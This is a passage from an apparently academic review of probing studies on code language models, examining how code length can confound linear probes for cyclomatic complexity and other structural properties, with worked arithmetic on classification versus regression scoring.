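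The information in a vector depends on which token it comes from. In a causal model, the first token attends only to itself, so its vector contains no information about the code that follows, and researchers use the last token instead. In a bidirectional model, a special token at the start can collect information from all the others, including the position vectors that such models normally add.

The precision of the length record will depend on the model. A value of 1/t changes quickly at first and then hardly at all. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much a token's absolute position affects attention in three rotary models, after accounting for the distance between tokens. Absolute position added 0.25 to 0.31 to the R² of the attention scores for the first five positions, but less than 0.01 beyond 100 tokens. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention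 Architectures*, trained small models that differed only in how they encode position, then probed them for position. Compared with a constant guess, the probes reduced the average error by 47% in the model without position encoding, but by only 15% in one with a modified rotary encoding. The probes had two layers, so a linear probe might find less.

The count can also be very accurate. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had Llama, Phi and Qwen models summarise sentences, and trained a small non-linear network to predict from each new token's vector how many tokens the model had written so far. R² was mostly between 0.94 and 0.99 for the output of the second layer's attention step, but between 0 and 0.32 in the first layer after the model had added the attention output to the token's own vector. So the count comes from attention, not the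 token itself. The summaries were short, so the result may not extend to methods of several hundred tokens.

### Length already read and length still to come

Most of the results so far concern text the model has already processed, but a generative model may also have information about how much it will write. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested this with linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Olmo-3 and Mistral. The models answered prompts from seven datasets, including school mathematics, trivia and simple counting. One probe predicted the length of the answer from the last token of the prompt. A second predicted, at each token of the answer, how many tokens were left.

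The table shows the average error, in tokens, for Llama-3.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Predictor | Total length, before the answer | Tokens left, during the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always the median | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Length of the prompt | 52.4 | – |
| Length and words of the prompt | 50.5 | – |
| Counting down from the first probe's estimate | – | 44.0 |
| Linear probe | 42.3 | 36.6 |

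On the natural-language datasets, the first probe's error was between 57% and 88% of the error from guessing the median. The second probe beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset that Merzouk and colleagues ran, and beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of them. So in most cases the vectors inside an answer contain more recent information than the estimate made at the start. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the error on GSM8K rose to about 67, close to the error from guessing the median.

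Much of the 42-token error is unavoidable because the models choose words partly at random. Ten answers to the same GSM8K prompt differed from their median by 30 to 35 tokens on average. A predictor given only the prompt's length and words achieved half of the first probe's improvement over predicting the median, so some of what the probe finds is probably available from the question alone.

The direction a probe finds may also be specific to its training data. Probes trained on natural-language datasets beat the median on a different dataset in 29 of 44 cases, but probes trained on counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. In counting tasks, the number in the prompt fixes the answer's length, so a probe can learn any direction that tracks that number. The study also excluded answers longer than 1,024 tokens, which removed more than 30% of the answers in the dataset with the longest answers.

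Merzouk and colleagues then added the probe's direction to Llama's vectors at one layer while it was answering. The mean answer length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, depending on the sign and strength of the change, compared with 227 without it. They did not try a random direction for comparison, and they say the result does not show that the model normally uses this estimate.

For a complexity probe, the confound is input length, since the model is given the whole method. *How Much is Left?* does not measure input length, and the length of existing text seems to arise differently from the length of text still to come. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on training models to write to a given length, probed Qwen2.5-7B at the first and last tokens of its answers. The length of the finished answer was readable at the last token from the second layer, while the length to come was hardly readable at the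 first token before about the tenth layer.

Output length becomes a confound when a probe reads the model's vectors for the prompt and predicts something about code the model has not yet written, such as whether it will be correct. Harder tasks tend to need longer programs, so a probe could score well by predicting the program's length. A baseline that sees only the length of the prompt would account for only part of this effect.

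### What a linear probe can gain

The vectors thus often encode length linearly, so a linear probe for complexity can use it. The most direct evidence for code models comes from probes trained to predict code length, a task that Karmakar and Robbes include in INSPECT. Even imperfect length information can matter. If a probe recovers length with an R² of q, and the vectors contain nothing else about complexity, its R² for complexity falls from r² to q × r², where r is again the correlation between length and complexity. When q is 0.9, the R² for complexity is still 0.36 for the Java methods that Landman and colleagues measured and 0.64 for the mixed-language methods of Chin and Holmes.

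## Scores from probing suites for code models

A probing suite is a set of probing tasks that researchers run in the same way on several models to compare their scores. Suites for code usually pair tasks about surface properties, such as length, with tasks about structure. Karmakar and Robbes built the first dedicated suite for code models in 2021 and expanded it into INSPECT two years later. Both versions probe for code length and cyclomatic complexity, but neither tests how well length alone predicts complexity.

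All of these scores are now out of date. The largest model in INSPECT has 223 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the 7-billion-parameter models in the studies of answer length above. Karmakar and Robbes also tried two decoder-only models, CodeGPT and CodeGen, which have the same basic design as today's large generative models. They left both out because the scores were so low that the researchers suspected other causes.

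### From four tasks to fifteen

The 2021 suite has four tasks, each with 10,000 Java examples split evenly among the labels. The tasks are to place a method in one of five length ranges (up to 50 tokens, 50 to 100, and so on), predict a method's complexity from 0 to 9, identify the syntactic type of a token, and detect a misspelled data type. Karmakar and Robbes ran the tasks on four models. BERT was trained only on English text, CodeBERT and CodeBERTa on code and its documentation, and GraphCodeBERT also on data flow, meaning where each variable gets its value.

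Complexity was the hardest task. GraphCodeBERT reached 46.7%, but BERT came second with 42.7%, ahead of CodeBERT (41.4%) and CodeBERTa (40.8%). Karmakar and Robbes found this surprising and suspected that the code models had failed to learn much about structure. Length is another possible explanation, which the 2021 paper does not discuss. BERT scored highest of the four on length, with 76% against 68% to 71% for the others, and encoding length well helps a probe predict complexity. BERT's English training text also contained the words `if`, `for` and `while`, which could help a probe find branches and loops.

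INSPECT has 15 tasks and adds five code models. Three tasks concern tokens, including the number of tokens in a method. Six use software metrics: distinct operators, distinct variables, control structures, maximum indentation, cyclomatic complexity, and the number of possible execution paths. The other six test whether the probe can detect corrupted code.

Karmakar and Robbes knew that length could distort the results. They counted distinct operators and variables instead of totals, which depend more on the size of a method, and dropped two tasks that used totals. They also turned the metrics into classes instead of predicting numbers, partly for the same reason.

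### How the selection of methods affects length

Karmakar and Robbes chose 10,000 Java methods for each task from about eight million, with 1,000 in each complexity class. They left out simple getters and setters, which fetch or set one value. Where possible they chose shorter methods, because many of the models accept no more than 512 tokens. About 3% of the methods were still too long for those models and were truncated. They also removed comments, tabs and line breaks, so a probe for indentation has to rely on information about braces and other code.

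Leaving out getters and setters probably weakens the link between length and complexity, since these methods are short and have no branches. The preference for short methods probably strengthens it. Methods without branches are so common that Karmakar and Robbes could easily find 1,000 short ones. Methods with nine decisions are rare and need more code, and the researchers note that rare labels sometimes forced them to accept longer methods.

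If each complexity class contains the shortest methods available, length may separate the classes more cleanly than in ordinary code, where long methods without branches make the classes overlap in length. The paper does not give the lengths for each class, but anyone could compute them from the public datasets.

### What the scores amount to

The table gives each model's accuracy at its best layer, in order of complexity score.

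| Model | Length (chance 20%) | Complexity (chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 82.8% | 39.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 80.0% | 36.8% |
| BERT (English text only) | 81.3% | 34.6% |
| CodeT5 | 86.3% | 31.1% |
| CodeBERTa | 83.4% | 29.0% |
| CodeReviewer | 88.5% | 28.1% |
| JavaBERT | 75.2% | 28.1% |
| UniXcoder | 81.8% | 28.1% |
| PLBART | 86.7% | 25.1% |

A linear probe can predict code length fairly well from all nine models. BERT scores higher on complexity than six of the eight code models. Each score comes from 2,000 test methods, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the four models that score between 28% and 29% are effectively tied.

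The scores also depend heavily on the data. For the four models in both studies, complexity accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points from 2021 to 2023, while length accuracy rose by 5 to 15. On length, BERT fell from first of four models to seventh of nine. The models were the same, so the differences must come from the choice of methods, the class boundaries or how the researchers trained the probes.

Karmakar and Robbes also examined confusion matrices, which show how often a probe predicts one class when the correct answer is another. On the counting and complexity tasks, the probes identified class 0 much better than any other class. They tended to predict one low class and one higher class too often. The probes could therefore detect whether a method had any branches, and to some extent whether it had few or many, but they were poor at predicting exact counts.

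Sorting methods into class 0, the remaining lower classes and the upper classes is enough to explain most of the scores. Suppose a predictor does this perfectly but gives the same answer for every method within a group. With ten equal classes, it is right about class 0, one lower class and one upper class, for an accuracy of 30%. Five of the eight code models score less than that, and CodeT5 scores only one point more.

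A probe could do this rough sorting by length, since the branchless methods in the dataset are probably the shortest and the most complex ones the longest. But the confusion matrices also fit a probe that relies on roughly how often `if` and `for` occur.

### Do models with a better record of length score higher on complexity?

Karmakar and Robbes list method size as a possible confound, but they expect its effect to be limited. One of their reasons is that the models' results on the length task look very different from those on the structural tasks. Their example is PLBART, which was trained to restore corrupted code and text. It has the second-best score on length but the worst on complexity and on each of the other five metric tasks.

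Across the eight code models, the rank correlation between length and complexity scores is about −0.29, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.5. Without PLBART, the correlation is exactly 0. In the 2021 results, which cover only four models, it is +0.6. The INSPECT results show no sign that models that score higher on length also score higher on complexity, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

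Even in a large sample, a lack of correlation across models would not show that the probes ignore length. The researchers train a separate probe for each model, and comparing models reveals only the effects of their differences. Suppose that length alone gives 25% accuracy in every model, and that other information adds nothing in one model, 5 points in another and 14 in a third. Length would then account for most of every score but none of the differences between them. INSPECT could be such a case, because all of its models encode length fairly well.

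PLBART's representations encode code length well, yet a linear probe on them scored only 25.1% on complexity. Length encoded this way is therefore probably not enough for a linear probe to score much above 25% on these methods. CodeBERT scores 14 points higher, and the difference may well come from something other than length.

This argument is weakened by the length task having only five classes, which can hide differences in how precisely models encode length. With classes 50 tokens wide, as in 2021, methods written like `clamp` with zero to four conditions would all fall into the shortest class, because they have 6 to 46 tokens. CodeBERT might encode these differences more finely than PLBART, and a complexity probe could use them. Settling this would require predicting complexity from exact token counts on the same methods.

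### If length did help

Karmakar and Robbes also argue that a stronger effect of length would reinforce their findings. If length accounted for much of the complexity scores, the models would represent structure even less well than the scores suggest.

Karmakar and Robbes's main conclusion, that code models do poorly on structural tasks, holds up well because a cue that inflates a low score can't turn it into evidence of hidden ability. The same defence would not work for a study that reported 90% accuracy and credited the model with structural knowledge. The defence also needs a small correction, because Karmakar and Robbes write of models relying too much on length, whereas a probing score can only reflect what the probe relies on. Low scores also don't prove that structural information is missing.

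Length could still distort the ranking of the models, because it may help some more than others. Suppose one model scores 31%, with 28 points from length and 3 from structure, and a second scores 29%, with 22 points from length and 7 from structure. The first would rank higher although it represents structure less well. Most neighbouring models in the table differ by about 2 points.

Karmakar and Robbes also use the ranking to suggest that the training objective is a key factor, since models with objectives suited to code tend to do better than models with generic ones. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT's lead on complexity is the part of the ranking that length is least likely to explain, because neither model stands out on length. Four code models score better than CodeBERT on length but worse on complexity.

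BERT can serve as a partial control because its length score is within two points of CodeBERT's. Its 34.6% on complexity is roughly the score a probe can reach from length and some familiarity with English keywords. By this estimate, CodeBERT's training on code adds about five points. The estimate assumes that both models encode length equally finely, which five length classes are too coarse to establish.

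### Later uses of the complexity task

Other researchers soon adopted complexity probes, and at least two groups reused the 2021 data. None of the three studies below controlled for length, although two also measured how well the same models encode it.

Saberi, Fard and Chen (2023), in *Utilization of Pre-trained Language Models for Adapter-based Knowledge Transfer in Software Engineering*, trained adapters on code and inserted them into RoBERTa, a model that had learned from natural language. Adapters are small trainable layers added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. With the adapters, RoBERTa did about as well on complexity as CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and Saberi and colleagues concluded that it had a good understanding of code structure.

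The adapted RoBERTa matched the two code models on length as well as complexity, and the original RoBERTa beat both code models on length. Comparable complexity scores might therefore not require any understanding of code structure. Saberi and colleagues note that the results follow similar trends on all their tasks and take this as a sign that the adaptation worked. But the length and complexity results would probably also follow similar trends if both probes were using length.

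In *Scaling Laws Behind Code Understanding Model*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained CoLSBERT, a much larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned (further trained) two versions each of CoLSBERT and three older models, one to search for code and the other to detect clones, which are pieces of code that do the same thing. They then ran the 2021 tasks on the last layer of each version.

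| Model | Length, after search | Complexity, after search | Length, after clone detection | Complexity, after clone detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 39.8% | 29.0% | 54.5% | 35.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 43.4% | 31.7% | 46.6% | 35.0% |
| UniXcoder | 49.9% | 34.7% | 56.4% | 37.1% |
| CoLSBERT | 61.2% | 34.4% | 70.5% | 40.5% |

The models that score higher on length mostly score higher on complexity too. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.8 for the models fine-tuned on search and 1 for those fine-tuned on clone detection. All four models also score higher on both tasks after fine-tuning on clone detection than after fine-tuning on search. Karmakar and Robbes rely on the opposite pattern. With only four models, these results are weak evidence that length helps the complexity probes. Fine-tuning may also preserve or damage many kinds of information at once, which would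 move the two scores together even if neither depended on the other.

Comparing the layers of a single model avoids some of these problems, because the training and test methods stay the same. In the CoLSBERT version for code search, length accuracy falls from layer to layer, while complexity accuracy first rises and then falls. In the layers where complexity accuracy rises as length accuracy falls, the complexity probe is probably using something other than encoded length information. In the three older models, the two accuracy curves have the same overall shape, so comparing them can't show whether the complexity probe relies on length. INSPECT provides intermediate evidence, because length accuracy is highest in the first half of the layers and complexity accuracy tends to peak slightly later.

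Shi and colleagues built their own complexity task from Python functions instead of reusing the Java data. They probed UniXcoder with a weighted combination of all its layers. Accuracy was 89.8% for the original model and 62.2% after fine-tuning for code search. Their only baseline was a set of random representations, which scored 34.8%.

The 89.8% is not directly comparable with UniXcoder's 28.1% in INSPECT because the two studies use different languages and data. Length could also still explain a score that beats random representations. Random vectors contain no information about length if they are pure noise, and if they come from an untrained network, they may contain some, but possibly less than a trained model's vectors do.

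Shi and colleagues suggest that the drop after fine-tuning may have occurred because code search depends little on structure. Another possible cause, given the results of Lin and colleagues, is a loss of information about length. After fine-tuning for search, the length scores of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were about 28 points below those that Karmakar and Robbes reported in 2021 on the same data. Part of that gap may be due to the choice of layer, since Lin and colleagues probed only the last one. But if UniXcoder also lost much of its information about length, that loss alone could have lowered its complexity score.

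### Probing tokens and trees

*Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) introduced an early suite of eight probing tasks, one of which was to predict the depth of a method's syntax tree. For this task, the probe read the average of the token vectors, and a baseline linear regression used only the number of tokens. The baseline did better than always guessing the median depth, so length helps to predict depth, but the pre-trained models did better than the baseline.

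Their vectors therefore contain information about depth that a linear fit on token count doesn't capture. Some of that information could still reflect length, because depth probably doesn't grow linearly with token count. A thirteenth assignment in `reset`, for example, would make the method longer but not its tree deeper. If depth levels off as methods grow, a curve would fit better than a line, and a linear probe on averaged vectors may be able to fit that curve. The result also doesn't carry over directly to complexity, since ten `if` statements in a row give a high complexity but a shallow tree.

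Most of the other tasks concern individual tokens. In one, the probe predicts a token's path from the root of the tree, for example first child, second child, first child. The length of the whole method helps little with that, but the token's identity could help a lot, so Troshin and Chirkova compared the probe with a baseline that always gives the most common path for each token. Again the models did better. When the researchers masked punctuation, scores fell on almost all tasks, whereas masking keywords had little effect. The probes seem to depend heavily on traces of brackets and semicolons, which mark where blocks and statements begin and end.

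Troshin and Chirkova's results are also more favorable to code models than INSPECT's. BERT did worse than the code models on six of the eight tasks. The exceptions were readability and telling correct from incorrect solutions to a programming problem, which had only 200 and 934 examples. Karmakar and Robbes attribute the difference partly to their own larger pool of methods, which let them balance the classes and choose harder examples.

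A probe can also predict the entire syntax tree. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) first converts each tree into a binary tree, in which every branching point has two branches, and then describes it with three lists. One list gives a number for every pair of neighbouring tokens, based on the height of the lowest node that contains both. Only the relative sizes of these numbers matter. In `clamp`, for example, the number is larger for the two tokens on either side of the boundary between two `if` statements than for two tokens inside the same condition. The other two lists contain the node labels, and all three together are enough to rebuild the tree.

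The probe projects the token vectors onto a smaller space and predicts the lists from the projected vectors. Hernández López and colleagues tested it on five models, using code in Python, JavaScript and Go. They found that the vectors contain the information needed to recover syntax trees, mainly in the middle layers, and that this information takes up only a small part of the available dimensions.

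Length is much less likely to confound this result. The probe gets one vector per token, so it already has the token count, which does not reveal where the tree divides. Simple cues can still help, since semicolons and closing braces mark many of the boundaries. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT score higher than CodeT5 and CodeBERTa, as they do on complexity in INSPECT, which gives that part of the ranking some independent support.

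A syntax tree also contains enough information to calculate cyclomatic complexity, because its nodes include the decision points. If a probe can recover the tree from the token vectors, those vectors together determine the complexity. But the information is spread over many tokens, and the decision points still have to be counted. INSPECT's complexity probe reads a single summary vector, so it can succeed only if the model has already encoded that count, or something that correlates with it, in that vector.

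## Predicting a number or choosing a class

Cyclomatic complexity is a count, so the obvious way to probe for it is regression, where the probe predicts the number itself. For INSPECT, Karmakar and Robbes instead chose classification. Their probe picks one of ten classes, and only an exact answer counts. They wanted to compare scores across tasks and to give less credit to a model that treats every long method as complex. They had tried regression while designing the study and found the scores deceptively good.

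The paper doesn't include those regression scores in its text or tables, so readers can't tell how much better they looked. Karmakar and Robbes do report that regression produced the same patterns across layers as classification, which is weak evidence against a big difference between the formats. Length scores in INSPECT peak in earlier layers than complexity scores, so if regression had relied on length much more heavily than classification did, its best layers would probably have been earlier.

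Accuracy is also only partly comparable across tasks, because the chance level differs. Still, it is easier to compare than the scores in Troshin and Chirkova's suite, which have no common scale. They kept syntax-tree depth as a regression task and scored it by mean absolute error, the average number of levels between the predicted and the true depth. For their other tasks, they reported the share of wrong answers.

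The argument about long methods is more important here, and simple arithmetic can test it.

### How much a rough guess earns

Suppose that a dataset has complexity labels from 0 to 9, all equally common. The average label is 4.5, and the variance, the average squared distance from 4.5, is 8.25. Now take a predictor that can only tell the simpler half of the methods from the more complex half. It predicts 2 for every method in the lower half and 7 for every method in the upper half. Its average squared error is 2, so

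R² = 1 − 2/8.25 = 0.76

Most researchers would call that a strong result. Used as a classifier, the same predictor is right only for labels 2 and 7, an accuracy of 20%. Length may well be enough for such a rough division, so Karmakar and Robbes had good reason to distrust high regression scores.

A similar calculation shows how accurate a length-only predictor would be at different values of R². It is an illustration, not a result from any dataset, and it assumes that the ten labels are equally common and that the predictor's errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread at every complexity. The standard deviation of the errors is then

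σ = √(8.25 × (1 − R²))

If the researcher rounds each prediction to the nearest whole number, the answer is exactly right when the error is smaller than 0.5 in either direction. The chance of that is

accuracy = 2Φ(0.5/σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For an R² of 0.7, σ is 1.57 and the accuracy is 25%.

| R² from length alone | σ | Exact, by rounding | Within one, by rounding | Exact, by a classifier |
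|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 19% | 54% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 1.57 | 25% | 66% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 30% | 76% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 42% | 90% | 46% |
| Random guessing | – | 10% | 28% | 10% |

The last column is for a classifier trained directly on the ten classes, which is closer to what a probing study does. The column assumes that length, suitably rescaled, equals complexity plus normal noise. Such a classifier does slightly better than rounding because training can set its cut-offs so that all the shortest methods go to class 0 and all the longest to class 9.

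On complexity, the nine models in INSPECT score from 25.1% (PLBART) to 39.5% (CodeBERT). By this arithmetic, length could produce the lowest score if it predicted complexity with an R² between 0.6 and 0.7. The highest score would require an R² between 0.86 and 0.89, and Karmakar and Robbes's 2021 scores, from 40.8% to 46.7%, would require between 0.87 and 0.92. For single methods from many projects, the corpus studies found an R² of 0.40 to 0.71 without logarithms. Length could therefore account for the weakest scores, but it could account for the strongest only if it predicts complexity far better in these datasets than in ordinary code. The probe would also have to recover length almost perfectly from the vectors.

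These figures are rough because real errors are not normally distributed and short methods vary much less in complexity than long ones. A length-only predictor would probably do better on class 0 and worse on the upper classes than calculated.

Exact classes thus shrink the advantage of length without removing it, by penalising imprecision from any source. A probe that picked up faint traces of `if` and `while`, with an R² of 0.7 and errors of the same kind, would also score about 25%. Only high accuracy can rule out length alone as the explanation, because methods of equal length differ too much in complexity for length to pick the right class most of the time. Length alone would need an R² of about 0.95 to reach 60% accuracy, for instance.

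This protection depends on having many narrow classes. With an R² of 0.7, the classifier in the table is right 29% of the time. Merging the ten labels into five pairs would raise its accuracy to about 51%, compared with 20% for guessing. With only two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, it would reach 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sorting code into "simple" and "complex" therefore rewards a rough estimate of length almost as much as regression does.

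### Ten classes from one direction

A linear classifier can use length in this way even to pick a class in the middle, which requires recognising a length that is neither too small nor too large. With ten classes, it computes ten weighted sums and picks the largest, and a middle class can have the largest sum for intermediate lengths.

Suppose that one direction in the vectors records length, and let *u* be a method's position along it, scaled so that u = k is typical of class *k*. The classifier can give each class the score

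score(k) = k × u − k²/2

For a method at u = 2.3, the scores of classes 0 to 4 are 0, 1.8, 2.6, 2.4 and 1.2, so the probe chooses class 2. Each score is a straight line in *u*, and the lines for higher classes are steeper. The lines for classes *k* and *k* + 1 cross at u = k + ½, so the ten lines divide the direction into ten intervals, one per class, in class order. Changing the lines' constant terms moves the cut-offs between intervals, and training can place them wherever they separate the classes best.

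In one respect, length is more useful for classification than for regression. A linear regression on *u* works well only if complexity rises in proportion to *u*. But Landman and colleagues found that complexity rises more slowly than length, and a model may record something like the logarithm of length. A classifier needs only a direction along which methods are in the right order, because it can fit either curve by spacing its cut-offs unevenly.

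### What balancing does to the correlation

Classification usually uses balanced classes. Most Java methods contain no decisions, so without balancing, a probe that always predicted "class 0" would usually be right.

Balancing also makes complex methods far more common than they are in practice. Compared with Landman and colleagues' Java corpus, methods without decisions fall from 65% to 10% of the data, while methods with nine decisions, which are rare in real code, rise to 10%. This spreads the labels out, and a wider spread can strengthen their correlation with length. If *V* is the variance of the labels, and *S* is the variance of length among methods of equal complexity, with length converted to units of complexity, then

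R² = V / (V + S)

In an invented collection where V is 2 and S is 3, length has an R² of 0.4. If balancing raises V to 8.25 and S stays the same, R² rises to 0.73, even though the methods and the relationship between length and complexity within each class have not changed.

S might not stay the same, though. Complex methods probably vary more in length than branchless ones, most of which are tiny, so a balanced set is likely to have a larger S. In this example, S would have to rise from 3 to about 12 to cancel the effect of the wider labels. That would mean the typical spread in length doubled, which seems quite possible. So balancing can strengthen the correlation, but to know whether it did, one has to measure the correlation on the balanced data.

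*JEMMA* (2022), the collection of Java methods that INSPECT draws on, gives the number of lines, the number of tokens and the cyclomatic complexity for individual methods. A researcher could therefore compare the correlation between length and complexity before and after balancing without running any model.

### What classification loses

Accuracy counts all wrong answers equally. If a method has a complexity of 5, predicting 4 is as bad as predicting 0. A predictor that was always off by one would have an accuracy of 0%, even though its R² would be 0.88. This is a serious problem for a property that a model might represent only approximately. The low accuracies in INSPECT could come from vectors that contain a fairly good estimate of complexity or almost no information about it. The confusion matrices are more useful than the accuracies for distinguishing these two cases.

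Some labels also have too many values to give each its own class. One is NPath complexity, the number of possible execution paths through a method. Karmakar and Robbes sort its values into bins. Each two-way decision in a sequence, as in `clamp`, doubles the number of paths, so ten would give 1,024. Ten decisions nested one inside another would give only 11.

No choice of bins suits such a label perfectly. With bins ten paths wide, methods like `clamp` with zero, one, two or three decisions would all fall into the first bin, while those with five decisions (32 paths) and six (64 paths) would be three bins apart. With bins that double in width, each additional decision in a row would move a method up one bin. That seems more sensible, but the label would then be close to a count of decisions for such methods, and would probably correlate with length about as strongly as cyclomatic complexity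 does. The choice of bins can therefore change how well length predicts the label.

Dividing a metric into classes can leave out some of the data. *LPASS* probes C and C++ functions for cyclomatic complexity in five classes, from 1 to 5, and for Halstead difficulty, a measure based on operators and operands, in six groups, most of them five points wide. The classes cover at least 85% of the samples, so up to 15% may be left out. *LPASS* also discards values of zero as not representative enough. If the labels came from a tool that omits the "plus one" in McCabe's formula, this would remove every function without a branch.

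Classification datasets often drop rare high values first, since there are too few of them to fill a class. These values are among the most useful for separating length from structure, because complexity varies widely among long methods of the same length. A dataset limited to methods with at most nine decisions contains few of these cases.

### Scores and labels between the two

Ordinal scores take the order of the classes into account. Examples are the share of predictions within one class of the right answer, the average distance from it, and the rank correlation between predictions and labels. All of these give credit for near misses, so they restore some of the credit that a length-only predictor loses when only exact matches count. In the illustration above, a length-only predictor with an R² of 0.7 is exactly right 25% of the time but within one class 66% of the time. Ordinal scores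 therefore describe a probe's predictive ability better than exact accuracy does, but they are no better at guarding against the length confound.

Scoring a regression within narrow bands of length avoids this trade-off. The researcher groups test methods of nearly equal length and compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average of the band. Length can't help much inside a band, so a length-only predictor scores close to zero, while near misses still earn partial credit. If the bands are narrow enough to remove all the variance that length explains, the score over all bands together is

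R²(within bands) = (R²(probe) − R²(length)) / (1 − R²(length))

If length alone reaches an R² of 0.7, a probe with an overall R² of 0.8 would score 0.33, and a probe with an overall R² of 0.7 would score 0. The two probes look similar on the usual scale, but the second predicts no better than length alone.

The bands have to be narrow relative to the length of the code. A 50-token band is narrow enough for methods of 1,000 tokens, but among the shortest methods it would group an empty method with `reset`-like methods of ten assignments. It makes more sense to limit the difference within a band to, say, 10% of the length. Narrow bands need a lot of data, and those with the shortest methods may have almost no variation in complexity left to predict. R² is unstable in such bands, so it is useful to report the average error in number of decisions as well.

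Another option is to keep regression but change the scale of the label. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained linear probes to predict the logarithms of 23 code metrics. They used C and C++ functions and language models they had already fine-tuned to find security flaws. They point out that most code metrics are counts, which typically follow a skewed Poisson distribution, and that taking logarithms brings them closer to the normal distribution that suits linear regression. They also computed each metric only on the part of the function that fit in the model's input, so the probe never had to predict properties of code the model had not received.

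The logarithm prevents a few giant functions from dominating the fit, but it does not weaken the link with length. In Landman and colleagues' Java corpus, R² for that link was higher on logarithms. The results of Weissberg and colleagues also suggest that size plays a large part. Their probes best predicted the number of nodes in the syntax tree, which is essentially a measure of size, with an R² of 0.91 for UniXcoder, 0.86 for PDBERT and 0.80 for CodeGen 2.5.

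Weissberg and colleagues take the high scores for some other metrics, such as the complexity of control structures and the number of pointer calculations, as evidence that the models can capture intricate patterns. But long functions contain more of both, and the experiment doesn't control for length, so a probe that could read only size might also have done quite well on them. This would fit the paper's broader conclusion that the models work at a surface level when they look for security flaws.

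### Labels less tied to size

Researchers can change the label instead of the score, choosing one that depends less on code length. Karmakar and Robbes did this by counting distinct operators and variables rather than their total occurrences. The two example methods show the effect of this choice and where it fails.

| | `reset` | `clamp` |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 54 | 36 |
| Operators, total | 12 | 6 |
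| Operators, distinct | 1 | 4 |
| Variables, total | 12 | 6 |
| Variables, distinct | 12 | 2 |

Both totals are higher for the longer method. The shorter method has more distinct operators, because `clamp` uses an assignment and three kinds of comparison while `reset` repeats a single operator twelve times. Java has only a few dozen operators, so the number of distinct ones soon levels off as methods grow. But a programmer can always introduce another variable, and `reset` has a new one on every line, so the number of distinct variables is still higher for the longer method.

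Counting distinct items reduces the length confound by different amounts, depending on what is counted. Even the number of distinct operators will tend to increase with length among short methods, where each new line has a good chance of containing an operator that has not appeared before. *JEMMA* lists each method's size, number of unique identifiers and total number of operators, so a researcher can check how closely at least these two counts follow size before building a task.

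Choosing a label because it is easier to control for code length changes what the probe tests. A probe that predicts distinct operators well has detected information about vocabulary, which is different from information about branches and loops. That result can't settle whether a model represents cyclomatic complexity.

### Choosing a format

Classification is better when the label has no natural order, or when it takes only a few values and the question is whether the vectors determine the exact one. Each value should then have its own class, since merging values makes length more useful for predicting the class. Regression is better when the label is a count with a wide range and an approximate answer would still be informative, as long as the researcher also scores the predictions within length bands. For a label like cyclomatic complexity, reporting both takes little extra work because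 they use the same vectors and labels. A high R² with low accuracy would then show that the probe can only estimate the label roughly, which might be possible from length alone.

A probe needs a direct test for length whether it predicts a number or a class. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses only two classes, correct and incorrect, yet prompt length alone predicts the class with an AUC of 0.657. Its probe still reaches an AUC of 0.842 after the linear effect of prompt length is removed from the vectors, which is evidence that the probe finds something other than length.

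## Length-only baselines and statistical removal of length

Most probing studies report some kind of control, but a probe that uses only code length can pass the usual ones. These controls test whether the probe could have learned the task without help from the representation, or whether the model's training made a difference.

### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors that ELMo, a language model, produces for each word. They were concerned that a large probe might do this by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

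A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was only 0.1 points better on the real tags, and its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

High selectivity doesn't show that a representation encodes code complexity, although Barez and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the representation encodes the property being probed. The control task works because words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random tag in training and use it again in testing. A complexity probe receives one vector per method, and the same method rarely appears twice. If every method had its own random label, any probe would score about 10% on ten classes, and selectivity would be accuracy minus chance. A probe that used only length and scored 25% on the real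 labels would have a selectivity of 15 points.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions another assumption, that a representation can't contain the answers to a random task. A vector that identifies its word already contains much of the information a control task requires. The paper's prompting method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

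A simpler control is to shuffle the real labels among the examples. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, did this with coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit programs and run tests over dozens of steps. Their linear probes predicted properties of the program at each point in a run, with an AUC of up to 0.83 for whether it passed all its tests. With shuffled labels, the AUCs for all properties fell to between 0.500 and 0.507.

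This shows that the probes did not produce their scores by memorising. But a predictor given only the step number would also fall to 0.5 with shuffled labels, and it might do quite well on the real ones. Two of the four properties compare the program with its starting state: whether fewer tests fail, and whether any previously passing test now fails. Both labels are negative by definition until the agent's first edit, so positive cases can only occur later in a run. Silva and colleagues cite earlier work in which failed runs were consistently longer than successful ones, but they report no baseline for length or step count.

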